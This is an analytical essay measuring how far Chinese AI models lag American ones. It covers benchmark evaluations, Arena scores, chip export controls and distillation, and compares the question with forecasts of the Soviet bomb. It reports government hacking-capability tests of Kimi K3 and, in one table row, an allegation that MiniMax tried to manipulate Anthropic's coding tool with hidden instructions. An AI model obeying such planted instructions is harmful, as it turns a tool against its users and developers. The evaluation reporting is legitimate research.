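| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing faults in public software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench | rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
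| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

All three models score 90 percent or more on the first two benchmarks, which leaves little room for a gap. V4 Pro falls well behind on the last three, none of which was in DeepSeek's report. Two of these, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set, are not public, so developers cannot easily train their models to do well on them. CAISI also committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it did not choose them because V4 Pro did badly on them.

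CAISI's method is still open to objections. It gave equal weight to five subjects but used only one benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, for abstract reasoning. V4 Pro did badly on that benchmark, which counted for as much as three mathematics benchmarks combined, on which it did well. scaling01 criticizes the Artificial Analysis index for using weights set by hand, and the same objection applies here. When CAISI assessed another Chinese model two months later, it left out abstract reasoning.

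The one-parameter model also assumes that a single number can describe an AI model's ability, which fits poorly when an AI model is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking. Outsiders cannot check CAISI's private tests, though publishing them would make them less useful.

Test conditions also affect the measured gap. CAISI ran every model with the same basic agent program, which may not draw out each model's best performance. In its later assessment, it found that a Chinese model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt supplied by the developer.

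CAISI also has an interest in the result. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." But some findings in CAISI's V4 report do not fit that message. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores and found V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

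These objections could plausibly take a few months off the estimate, but not enough to support the two-month figure. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested V4 Pro separately on hacking skills. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, V4 Pro matched an American model five months older on short tasks. On a long simulated attack, it did worse than a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier even when it was new.

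CAISI's other evaluations follow a similar pattern:

- In September 2025 the best American model it tested solved over 20 percent more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek V3.1, and the gap was smaller in other subjects.
- In December 2025 CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics benchmark, by 93.1 percent to 91.8. On a test of exploiting known software flaws, it scored 50.5 percent to GPT-5's 65.6.
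- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In hacking it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, which would mean a lag of two months or less. CAISI found it significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on PortBench. As with V4 Pro, the developer's figures implied a much shorter lag than CAISI's.

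### Percentages from Stanford and Bloomberg Intelligence

According to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, described the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models as "effectively closed". Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 in March 2026 and led ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 by 2.7 percent. That lead implies a score of about 1,464 for the Chinese model.

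These scores come from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores much like the Elo ratings of chess players. Only the difference between two scores matters. A model that leads by D points should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the votes, which is about 56 percent for a 39-point lead.

The percentage, by contrast, depends on the scale's arbitrary starting point. Arena could subtract 1,000 from every score without changing its predictions. The two models would then have 503 and 464 points, and the gap would be 8.4 percent. If Arena added 1,000 points instead, the gap would be 1.6 percent.

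Stanford's own figures do not support the claim that the gap has "effectively closed". In February 2025, R1 had 1,400 points and trailed o1 by 0.4 percent, or about 6 points. In March 2026 the gap was 39 points, more than six times as large. Comparing two dates proves little, though, because models from the two countries had traded places at the top several times in between.

Arena scores can also give a rough lag in months. The leading American score rose from about 1,406 to 1,503 in those 13 months, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, 39 points is about five months of American progress. This estimate uses scores from only two dates and assumes that Arena's scale didn't change between them. Still, five months is much closer to Epoch's and CAISI's estimates than the phrase "effectively closed" suggests.

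Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, also gives the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the gap averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, then fell to 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June. China Daily reports that it was about 3 percent by October, after DeepSeek released its V4.1 Flash model.

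If these are percentages of average benchmark scores, they make more sense than percentages of Arena points, because a score of zero on a benchmark means that the model solved nothing. But the size of the gap depends on how hard the benchmark is. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro was 3 percent behind GPT-5.5 on one mathematics benchmark (96 percent to 99) and 44 percent behind on PortBench. A fall in the gap from 15 percent to 3 could mean that Chinese models were catching up, or that the tests had become too easy to tell the best models apart.

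### Hacking tests of Kimi K3

Axios reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking. A week after the announcement, the British and American governments published a joint study of K3's hacking skills, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which the model was far behind.

The first test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model receives a flawed version and has to build the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32.2 percent and the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The American models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 did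 so on none.

The second test is a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The best American models had done so in six or seven out of ten. An occasional success may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

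The study was preliminary, and it estimated K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. The testers switched off some safeguards on the American models, so the scores reflect what the models can do, which may differ from what the public can get them to do. The simulated network had no defenders, which made it easier to attack than a well-run real one. These limitations are unlikely to account for a difference as large as the one between 32 percent and 76 percent.

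A Chinese model can therefore match an American one in ordinary conversation and still be far behind in hacking. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for it, but scaling01 points out that the 35 included none for hacking and no serious test of mathematics. When Epoch AI tested K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

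### Backward-looking and forward-looking lag

Every lag given in months so far has been a *backward-looking lag*, the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. A *forward-looking lag* is the time until the follower reaches the leader's current level. The two lags are equal if both sides improve at the same steady pace, but often they don't.

Epoch found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 ECI points in early 2026. By scaling01's estimates, Anthropic's best score was rising by 25 points a year and Moonshot's by 13.8. At those rates, Anthropic would take just under four months to gain 8 points, and Moonshot would take seven.

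scaling01 calculated both lags for K3. Its estimated ECI score was 155.5, which put it between two OpenAI models released in early February and early March 2026, so its backward-looking lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. By the same method, the Artificial Analysis index gave only 1.2 to 1.6 months. scaling01 trusts the ECI more, because the other index gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems and takes no account of how hard each benchmark is.

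For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 took Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as the leader. It launched on 7 April 2026 and had an estimated score of 161. If Chinese models kept improving at their recent pace, they would reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after the launch, with a likely range of about 9 to 14 months. Moonshot's trend was steeper than the combined Chinese one and would reach that score in late December 2026. These forecasts extrapolate trends and could easily be wrong, but the central 11-month estimate is twice the backward-looking lag.

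The two lags differ most after the leader makes a sudden jump. On the day of the jump, the backward-looking lag hardly changes, because the follower still matches the same earlier model, but the forward-looking lag grows, because the follower has more catching up to do.

K3 did better at hacking than GLM-5.2, which CAISI had found level with Opus 4.6, a model from February. It did worse than Mythos Preview, which scored 57 percent on ExploitBench. So K3's backward-looking lag in hacking was probably between three and five months, no longer than its lag in general. But American models had made unusually large gains during those months. UK AISI had found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured. It estimated that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025,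 but warned that this did not show that the next open-weight models would repeat the April jumps.

A government that wants to know how long it will be the only one with a new capability needs the forward-looking lag. Almost everyone publishes the backward-looking lag because it requires no forecast.

### Models that nobody outside the company can use

Most comparisons also date a model from its release, although its developer has had it for longer. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. Claude Fable 5, which has about the same ECI score, came out on 9 June. A comparison of only generally available models would therefore date this level of capability three and a half months after Anthropic's employees first had it.

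Chinese companies also have models before they release them, so the true American lead is not necessarily three and a half months longer than it looks. Only the difference between the American and Chinese release delays affects the lag. scaling01 suggests that American companies' more thorough safety testing might add about a month. The difference could be larger when an American company decides not to release a model at all, but outsiders have no good way to measure that.

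### Estimates up to late 2026

By October 2026, who appeared to be ahead could depend on the index used. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that an improved version of K3 had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. A day earlier, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the ECI. They also reported that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in hacking, at the upper end of UK AISI's range from July.

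In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had a record ECI score of 174, 14 points above Fable 5's score in June. At the pace scaling01 estimated in July, Moonshot would need about a year to gain 14 points. Later in November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months.

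Other estimates from the autumn were shorter or vaguer. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported a 4-month estimate from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts the gap at 3 to 12 months. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that the gap was 2 to 3 months, about one generation of models.

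The lags in this table are backward-looking unless it says otherwise.

| Date | Source | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to end of 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, best Chinese against best American model | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| March 2026 | Stanford, in Caixin Global | Arena votes | 2.7%, or about 39 points |
| January–May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI, open-weight against closed models | 4 months; 6 by a stricter rule |
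| May 2026 | CAISI | item response model, DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews.com | percentage gap in performance | 6% |
| July 2026 | CAISI | item response model, GLM-5.2 | about 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | hacking tests, open-weight against closed models | 4–7 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 months |
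| July 2026 | scaling01 | ECI, Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | ECI trend, Chinese models to reach Mythos Preview | 11 months, forward-looking |
| September 2026 | Center for a New American Security, in Huxiu | think-tank estimate | 3–12 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | open-weight against frontier American models | 4 months |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | percentage gap in performance | about 3% |
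| October 2026 | Epoch AI, in Mantell and Stewart | hacking tests, open-weight against closed models | 6–7 months |
| November 2026 | Ahmed | journalist's forecast | could grow to 9 months |

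## What lets a follower in AI catch up, and what holds it back

Chinese companies have stayed within months of the American frontier despite having far less computing power. They compensate partly with good engineering and partly with help from American models, though people disagree about how much each contributes. Most of what they rely on has a counterpart in the Soviet bomb programme, but some of the comparisons are weak.

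### Chips

Computing power limits how many experiments a company can run, how large a model it can then train and how many customers it can serve. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, cites a White House report that puts the US share of the world's computing power at 74 percent, which leaves 26 percent for China and all other countries.

Export controls are only part of what holds Chinese AI companies back. In April 2026 Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that these companies also had much less money than their American competitors. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. On average, each of the four would spend about nine times as much that year as Alibaba planned to spend per year.

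Smuggling is the hardest source of chips to measure, because everyone involved hides it. Kyle Chan lists it among the likely reasons that Chinese laboratories have stayed close to the leaders. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Even if he was right, one company's use of banned chips doesn't show how many have been smuggled in total.

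Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in other countries. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, told exporters that they needed licenses to supply advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world (BIS, 2026). But a Chinese company could still use chips that belonged to someone else. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix was running Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Malaysian data center.

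A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to keep companies from getting around the existing restrictions by computing remotely, according to the press release from BIS (2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips if a data center uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the user is a qualifying American company.

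The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese company, usually goes six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter said the company expected that interval to stretch to a year or longer if it lost all its overseas computing.

Suppose a new Moonshot model is five months behind the frontier on the day it comes out. If American companies keep improving steadily, each month without a new release adds a month to the lag. If the next model comes out after six months, the lag grows to 11 months before falling back to five, and averages eight. With a year between releases, the lag reaches 17 months. If the next model then makes up a full year of American progress, the lag falls back to five months and averages 11 over the cycle. If it makes up only the usual six months, the lag gets six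 months longer every year.

This is close to a worst case. The rule requires licences and doesn't cover smaller amounts of computing, and other Chinese companies may release models while Moonshot waits. Still, the rented chips seem to have mattered. The Business Times reports that Asian data centers were soon looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the hourly rent for Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7 percent in the weeks after the end of October, though rents can fall for other reasons.

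The remaining source is China's own chip industry. Kyle Chan reports that Chinese chips made up 41 percent of the Chinese market in 2025, while Nvidia alone had held 90 percent or more before 2023. Market share exaggerates the industry's progress, because export controls removed much of the competition. Output is a better guide, and it is substantial. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and another Chinese company, Cambricon, planned to deliver 500,000.

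These chips are much weaker than Nvidia's best. Huawei compensates by connecting many of them into one system, which uses more power than a comparable American one. The worst shortage is of factories that can make advanced chips. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which cannot sell them to China. Chinese chipmakers use older machines and print the same layer in several passes, which spoils many chips and makes the rest more expensive. They still hope to increase advanced production fivefold within one to two years.

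*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, without Nvidia's. Within weeks of its release in June 2026, the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. People may use a model because it is cheap, so its popularity is better evidence that Chinese chips can train a useful model than that they can train a frontier one.

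Uranium is the nearest Soviet counterpart to chips. The H800s that DeepSeek bought before Washington banned them resemble the 100 tons of oxide that the Soviets found in Germany, which the Americans had failed to secure in time. Chinese chip factories resemble the Central Asian mines, which yielded little uranium per ton of ore but had a government willing to pay. The rented data centers resemble the mines of Eastern Europe, which supplied most of the Soviet uranium. Washington could not close those mines because the Soviet Union controlled Eastern Europe, but it has much more influence over a data center in Malaysia that needs American chips.

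### Distillation

A company distils another company's model by sending it many prompts and training its own model on the answers. It can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's work or to write practice tasks. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This produces the kind of reasoning that American companies often hide from customers.

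In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

These exchanges contain very little text compared with what a model learns from at the start of training. Even at 10,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to about 0.01 percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens it used for V3. But a company needs far fewer examples later in training. DeepSeek used about 800,000 in one of the main stages of building R1, so 150,000 would be almost a fifth of that total. Distillation can therefore supply a large share of the examples that teach a model to reason, write code or use tools, but the company still has to train the underlying model itself. That training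 made up about 95 percent of the published cost of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 together.

Distillation also does not reveal how the American company built its model, or provide the chips to run a new one. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, drew a stronger conclusion in September: "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," as reported by Chan Ho-him (2026) in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. A company that only copied would stay behind, but "never" is too strong, because a model can keep improving after distillation, for instance through training on mathematics problems with known answers, the method used for R1-Zero.

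Bessent was speaking on 8 September, the day the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the allegations:

| Company | Period | Alleged activity |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | since late 2024 | organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok |
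| Moonshot | from mid-2025 | millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT, for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | late 2025 | distilling Claude and GPT-5 to improve Qwen |
| MiniMax | not given | extracting reasoning and training data, and trying to manipulate Anthropic's coding tool with hidden instructions |
| StepFun | late 2025 to early 2026 | extracting reasoning and coding ability |
| Z.ai | by mid-2026 | billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus |

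The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, according to the news site CyberScoop. They wrote only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware. They also pointed out that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure left out the cost of data it had obtained through distillation.

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. The Chinese government did reply, but its arguments are in some tension. In July, a spokesperson for the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations lacked any actual evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). After the September accusations, the ministry called distillation a common and neutral practice, according to an article in the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, *China dismisses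 US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). If distillation is that common, it would be surprising if Chinese companies had never distilled American models.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, made a more specific defence in July, after Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports his joke that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS", by his count the time between the two models' public releases. Even counting from 9 June, when Fable 5 first came out, Moonshot had only five weeks.

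That is a good argument against Moonshot having built K3 mainly from Fable 5, but it does not rule out using Fable 5 in the last stages of training, or older American models throughout. A company can switch models quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that by 30 September OpenAI had decided that Moonshot had.

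Other critics told Shen's newspaper, or wrote online, that distilling an AI model is not theft because its output has no copyright. They may be right about the law, but whether distillation is legal doesn't affect how much it helped.

Several analysts give more credit to efficiency. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group told Osmonbekov that Chinese laboratories had cut about tenfold the calculation needed for *attention*, the step in which a model relates each piece of text to the others. He thinks they found the method because they lacked the resources for the wasteful one. Kyle Chan adds that the laboratories publish their innovations, which American researchers recognise as genuine, and that distillation does "not fully explain" their progress. By contrast, an analysis in the online journal Just Security emphasises that the efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone".

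These positions are compatible, but the effect of making distillation harder is better evidence than either. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November 2026. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that better American safeguards against distillation were part of the reason for the delay. Z.ai had still hoped to finish by the end of the year, before the new chip rule threatened to push the release into 2027. On this account, the safeguards delayed the model by a month or two. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model a quarter of the size, which it said performed like models of two to three trillion weights. One delay at one company is thin evidence, but it suggests that distillation saves Chinese companies some time and that their models don't mainly depend on it.

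Espionage is the obvious Soviet counterpart to distillation, but the two provide almost opposite things. Fuchs described how the American bomb worked, and the Soviets had to make everything themselves. A company that distils a model gets samples of its output but no description of how it works. The company also needs continuing access, which the model's American developer can try to cut off, whereas nothing the Americans did after June 1945 could take back what Fuchs had already told the Soviets.

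### Methods, people and secrets

Published research lets a follower skip experiments that others have already done. Nearly every large language model uses the attention mechanism that Google researchers described in a 2017 paper. The nearest counterpart in the Soviet case is the Smyth Report, but that knowledge went only from leader to follower. Chinese companies now publish a great deal themselves and learn from one another. For example, Z.ai adopted a form of attention developed by DeepSeek that needs less computation.

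Open weights save even more work, because a company can start from a finished model. Meta's Llama models were once the standard choice, but Alibaba's Qwen has overtaken them in popularity, and Chinese models now have more total downloads than American ones on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. American companies also benefit. For example, Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen. Since the best American models are closed, open weights probably now spread ability more among Chinese companies than from the United States to China.

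The Soviet programme had good physicists before it had any uranium, and China has plenty of good AI researchers. Kyle Chan reports that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022, though some of them live in the United States. The dozens of Chinese companies that Gul counts as producing strong models are further evidence. Gul notes that Xiaomi, best known for its phones, accounted for nearly a fifth of the use on OpenRouter within a year of releasing its first MiMo models in 2025. A workforce of this size is better compared with the Soviet Union's own physicists, whom many Americans underestimated, than with the 300 or so German specialists in the Soviet programme.

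Theft of secrets could matter more than any of this. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights could run the model the same day, given enough chips. Stealing the training methods would mean repeating the work, but the thief could go on to build the next model, so this kind of theft is the closest equivalent to what Fuchs did. In 2024 the Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

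The American accusations of 2026 described here concern distillation and chips, not the theft of a frontier model's weights by a Chinese company. The lack of such an accusation is only weak evidence that no theft has occurred, since the authorities did not arrest Fuchs until after the Soviet test.

Finally, a follower benefits from knowing that something works. OpenAI did not publish the method behind o1-preview, but releasing the model showed that long reasoning worked. Within about four months, DeepSeek and three other Chinese laboratories had announced models of the same type. It is impossible to say how much OpenAI's demonstration sped them up, since some may already have been working on the idea. Hiroshima likewise showed the Soviets that an atomic bomb worked, but it was a single demonstration, while every new American model gives Chinese companies another.

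Hiroshima also led Stalin to make the bomb a top priority. China has not given AI models quite the same priority. Kyle Chan says its policymakers care more about using AI across the economy than about reaching human-level AI first. But he describes China's effort to make its own chips as "Manhattan Project-like", and says American export controls made it urgent.

### Whether chips are a better chokepoint than uranium

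American officials thought uranium was scarce, but only because hardly anyone had looked for it. A follower in AI can't find more advanced chips by searching. They are scarce because very few factories can make them, and those factories depend on machines that take years to develop.

Chips are also easier to count than uranium ore was. In 1947 American analysts had to guess how much ore the Soviets had from prewar geological surveys. In 2026 market researchers publish sales figures for Chinese chips, manufacturers announce how many they plan to make, and analysts know roughly which machines the factories have. Some supply remains hidden, including smuggled chips and chips that intermediaries run for Chinese companies. Manufacturing may also bring surprises. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, though Kyle Chan expects commercial use to be years away.

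People were surprised in January 2025 mostly by how much DeepSeek had done with a modest number of chips. A good count of chips would not have prevented that surprise, because how much a developer can do with its chips depends on its methods, which are harder to observe than factories.

Chips have another advantage over uranium as a chokepoint. The first Soviet bomb needed a fixed amount of uranium, and once the Soviets had enough, American efforts to deny them more could no longer delay the test. A company trying to match the leading AI models needs more computing power each year, because those models keep improving. Chip controls can therefore keep holding a follower back long after it has trained its first good model.

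They do much less to stop it from reaching any particular level. Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls fourfold a year. If so, a company that can spend only a quarter as much as the leader, but learns the same methods, will match the leader's current model a year later. In general, a company that can spend 1/*R* as much will be behind by

lag in years = log *R* / log 4

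If Alibaba's investment, a ninth of the American average, were a fair guide to what Chinese companies can spend on training, the lag at Amodei's rate would be about 19 months. Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months from 2023 to 2025. The comparison is very rough because companies also spend this money on serving customers, and Amodei's rate is a guess. Still, it suggests that Chinese companies do better than their budgets alone would predict, and the inputs other than money could account for the difference.

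### Whether the controls have lengthened the lead

*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that some experts put the American lead at three years or more when Washington introduced the first controls on advanced chips in October 2022. By July 2026, after K3, the lead had "seemingly shrunk" to weeks, which looks bad for the controls.

Much of that change was in what people believed. On Epoch AI's index, the lag was never longer than 14 months after 2022, and in July 2026 it was still several months by most measures. No one can compare the lag before and after the controls, because the controls began less than two months before ChatGPT came out and the current race started. The lag might have been even shorter without the controls.

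There is good reason to think that US controls have held China back. Kyle Chan, who wants Washington to rely less on them, agrees that they have slowed China in the near term by making large amounts of computing hard to get. Chinese researchers blame the shortage of computing for their low chances of overtaking the Americans, and Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after releasing K3. By November 2026, after the remote-access rule and the crackdown on distillation, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* described Chinese developers as suddenly in serious trouble.

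Anthropic adds that distillation has made the controls look weaker than they are, because people credit Chinese progress to innovation when much of it comes from American models. It also argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported the controls, so it has an interest in both claims. The delay to GLM-5.5 gives some support to the first claim.

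The controls have also been inconsistent. In January 2026, between rounds of tightening, the Commerce Department made it easier to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse a licence, but would now judge each application on its merits if the exporter met certain conditions, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The Federal Register lists these conditions, which included testing every shipment and listing any remote users in China. We can learn little from such a period about how well strict and lasting controls would work.

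The case that controls have spurred substitutes is strongest for chips. Before the controls, Chinese companies bought Nvidia's chips and had little reason to buy worse ones. Now Huawei and Cambricon have guaranteed customers, and Chinese model developers have to make their software work on Chinese hardware. China had wanted its own chip industry since well before 2022, so the controls are not the only reason for this shift, but Kyle Chan thinks they may speed up the industry's development over the medium and long term. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in the 1940s, when American controls on pumps and other equipment forced Soviet industry to start making its own.

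The argument is weaker for efficient methods. A shortage of chips may have led Chinese laboratories to invent forms of attention that need less computation, but the laboratories published these methods, and American companies can use them with many more chips. A Chinese chip factory, by contrast, supplies mostly Chinese companies.

The controls have therefore probably lengthened the American lead, perhaps by months, but they will have less effect as Chinese factories improve. It is unclear how soon they will improve. Even a fivefold increase in Chinese output would leave a large gap if American companies kept expanding at their current rate.

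American analysts made a mistake in 1948 when they assumed, with almost no way to check, that export controls were holding back Soviet atomic plants. The effect of the remote-access rule will be easier to check. Moonshot released K3 in July 2026 and, at its usual interval, would release its next major model in about January 2027. Much of that model's training would have taken place before the rule, so the model after it will be the better test.

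## How far the two surprises are alike as errors of forecasting

In July 1948 ORE gave mid-1953, 60 months away, as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The test came after 14 months, so ORE's forecast was about 4.3 times the actual time. In 1945 Groves had allowed the Soviets up to 20 years, five times the four they took. People who believed America had a two-year lead in AI overestimated it by a factor of 1.7 to 5.6, depending on which measurement of the lag is used.

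| Forecast | Expected | Actual | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groves, November 1945, upper figure | 20 years | about 4 years | 5 |
| ORE, July 1948, most probable date | 60 months | 14 months | 4.3 |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee, July 1948 | 30 months | 14 months | 2.1 |
| ORE, July 1948, earliest date | 24 months | 14 months | 1.7 |
| Two-year AI lead, against the longest lag on Epoch AI's index | 24 months | 14 months | 1.7 |
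| Two-year AI lead, against Epoch AI's average for 2023–2025 | 24 months | 7 months | 3.4 |
| Two-year AI lead, against the lag when R1 came out | 24 months | 4.3 months | 5.6 |

These ratios depend heavily on the starting date. ORE repeated its mid-1953 date five days before the test, and by the same arithmetic that estimate was wrong by a factor of about 280. This is 65 times the factor for a year earlier, although the predicted date had not changed. Comparing whole lags, measured from the first American test, is safer. A Soviet bomb in mid-1953 would have meant a lag of about 96 months. The real lag was 49 months, so ORE was wrong by a factor of 1.9.

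The claims about AI also concerned a whole lag, so 1.9 is the fairer figure for comparison. In May 2024, when Schmidt put the American lead at two to three years, the lag on Epoch AI's index was at its longest, 14 months. His estimate was too high by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6, an error about as large as ORE's. Anyone who still believed in a two-year lead that September, when OpenAI released o1-mini, should have expected a Chinese equivalent in September 2026. R1 came out in January 2025, so that forecast was slightly further off than Groves's. But reasoning models were new and unusually cheap to copy that winter, so the ratio of 3.4, based on the average lag, is a better summary.

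Some people forecast well. Harrison Brown and the Franck Committee had the right year for the Soviet bomb, and in April 2023 Brad Smith of Microsoft put the lead in AI at "months, not years". Others abandoned a good forecast, or replaced one that was too short with one that was too long. Gordin recounts that Senator Vandenberg gave the Soviets perhaps two years in December 1945, about half the true figure, and up to five by April 1946, about one and a half times the true figure. Gordin also writes that the test surprised even the people whose forecasts had been roughly right.

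### Likenesses and differences

In both cases forecasters let one scarce input outweigh everything else. Steury writes that American analysts thought the Soviet shortage of high-grade ore cancelled out whatever the Soviets had gained from German scientists or from spying. Raimondo was similarly confident about chips. But ORE misjudged how much uranium the Soviets could get, while believers in a two-year AI lead mostly misjudged how much a company could do with the chips it had.

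In 1949, Americans also plainly underrated their rival's skill. Zakaria, in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, says of AI that the assumption of a safe American lead "now looks like hubris", the word Lowenhaupt also used of ORE. The charge is harder to prove for AI, because the chairman of Alibaba also thought China was two years behind, and he had no obvious reason to look down on Chinese engineers.

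American opinion had also been the opposite not long before DeepSeek. In Engelsberg Ideas' *China’s AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems*, Alice Han recalls that in 2018, when the investor Kai-Fu Lee published *AI Superpowers*, the prevailing view was that China was winning because of its consumer data, driven engineers and permissive government. Within about six years the consensus was that China was behind and unlikely to catch up. That looks more like a change in fashion than the settled contempt many Americans had for Soviet science.

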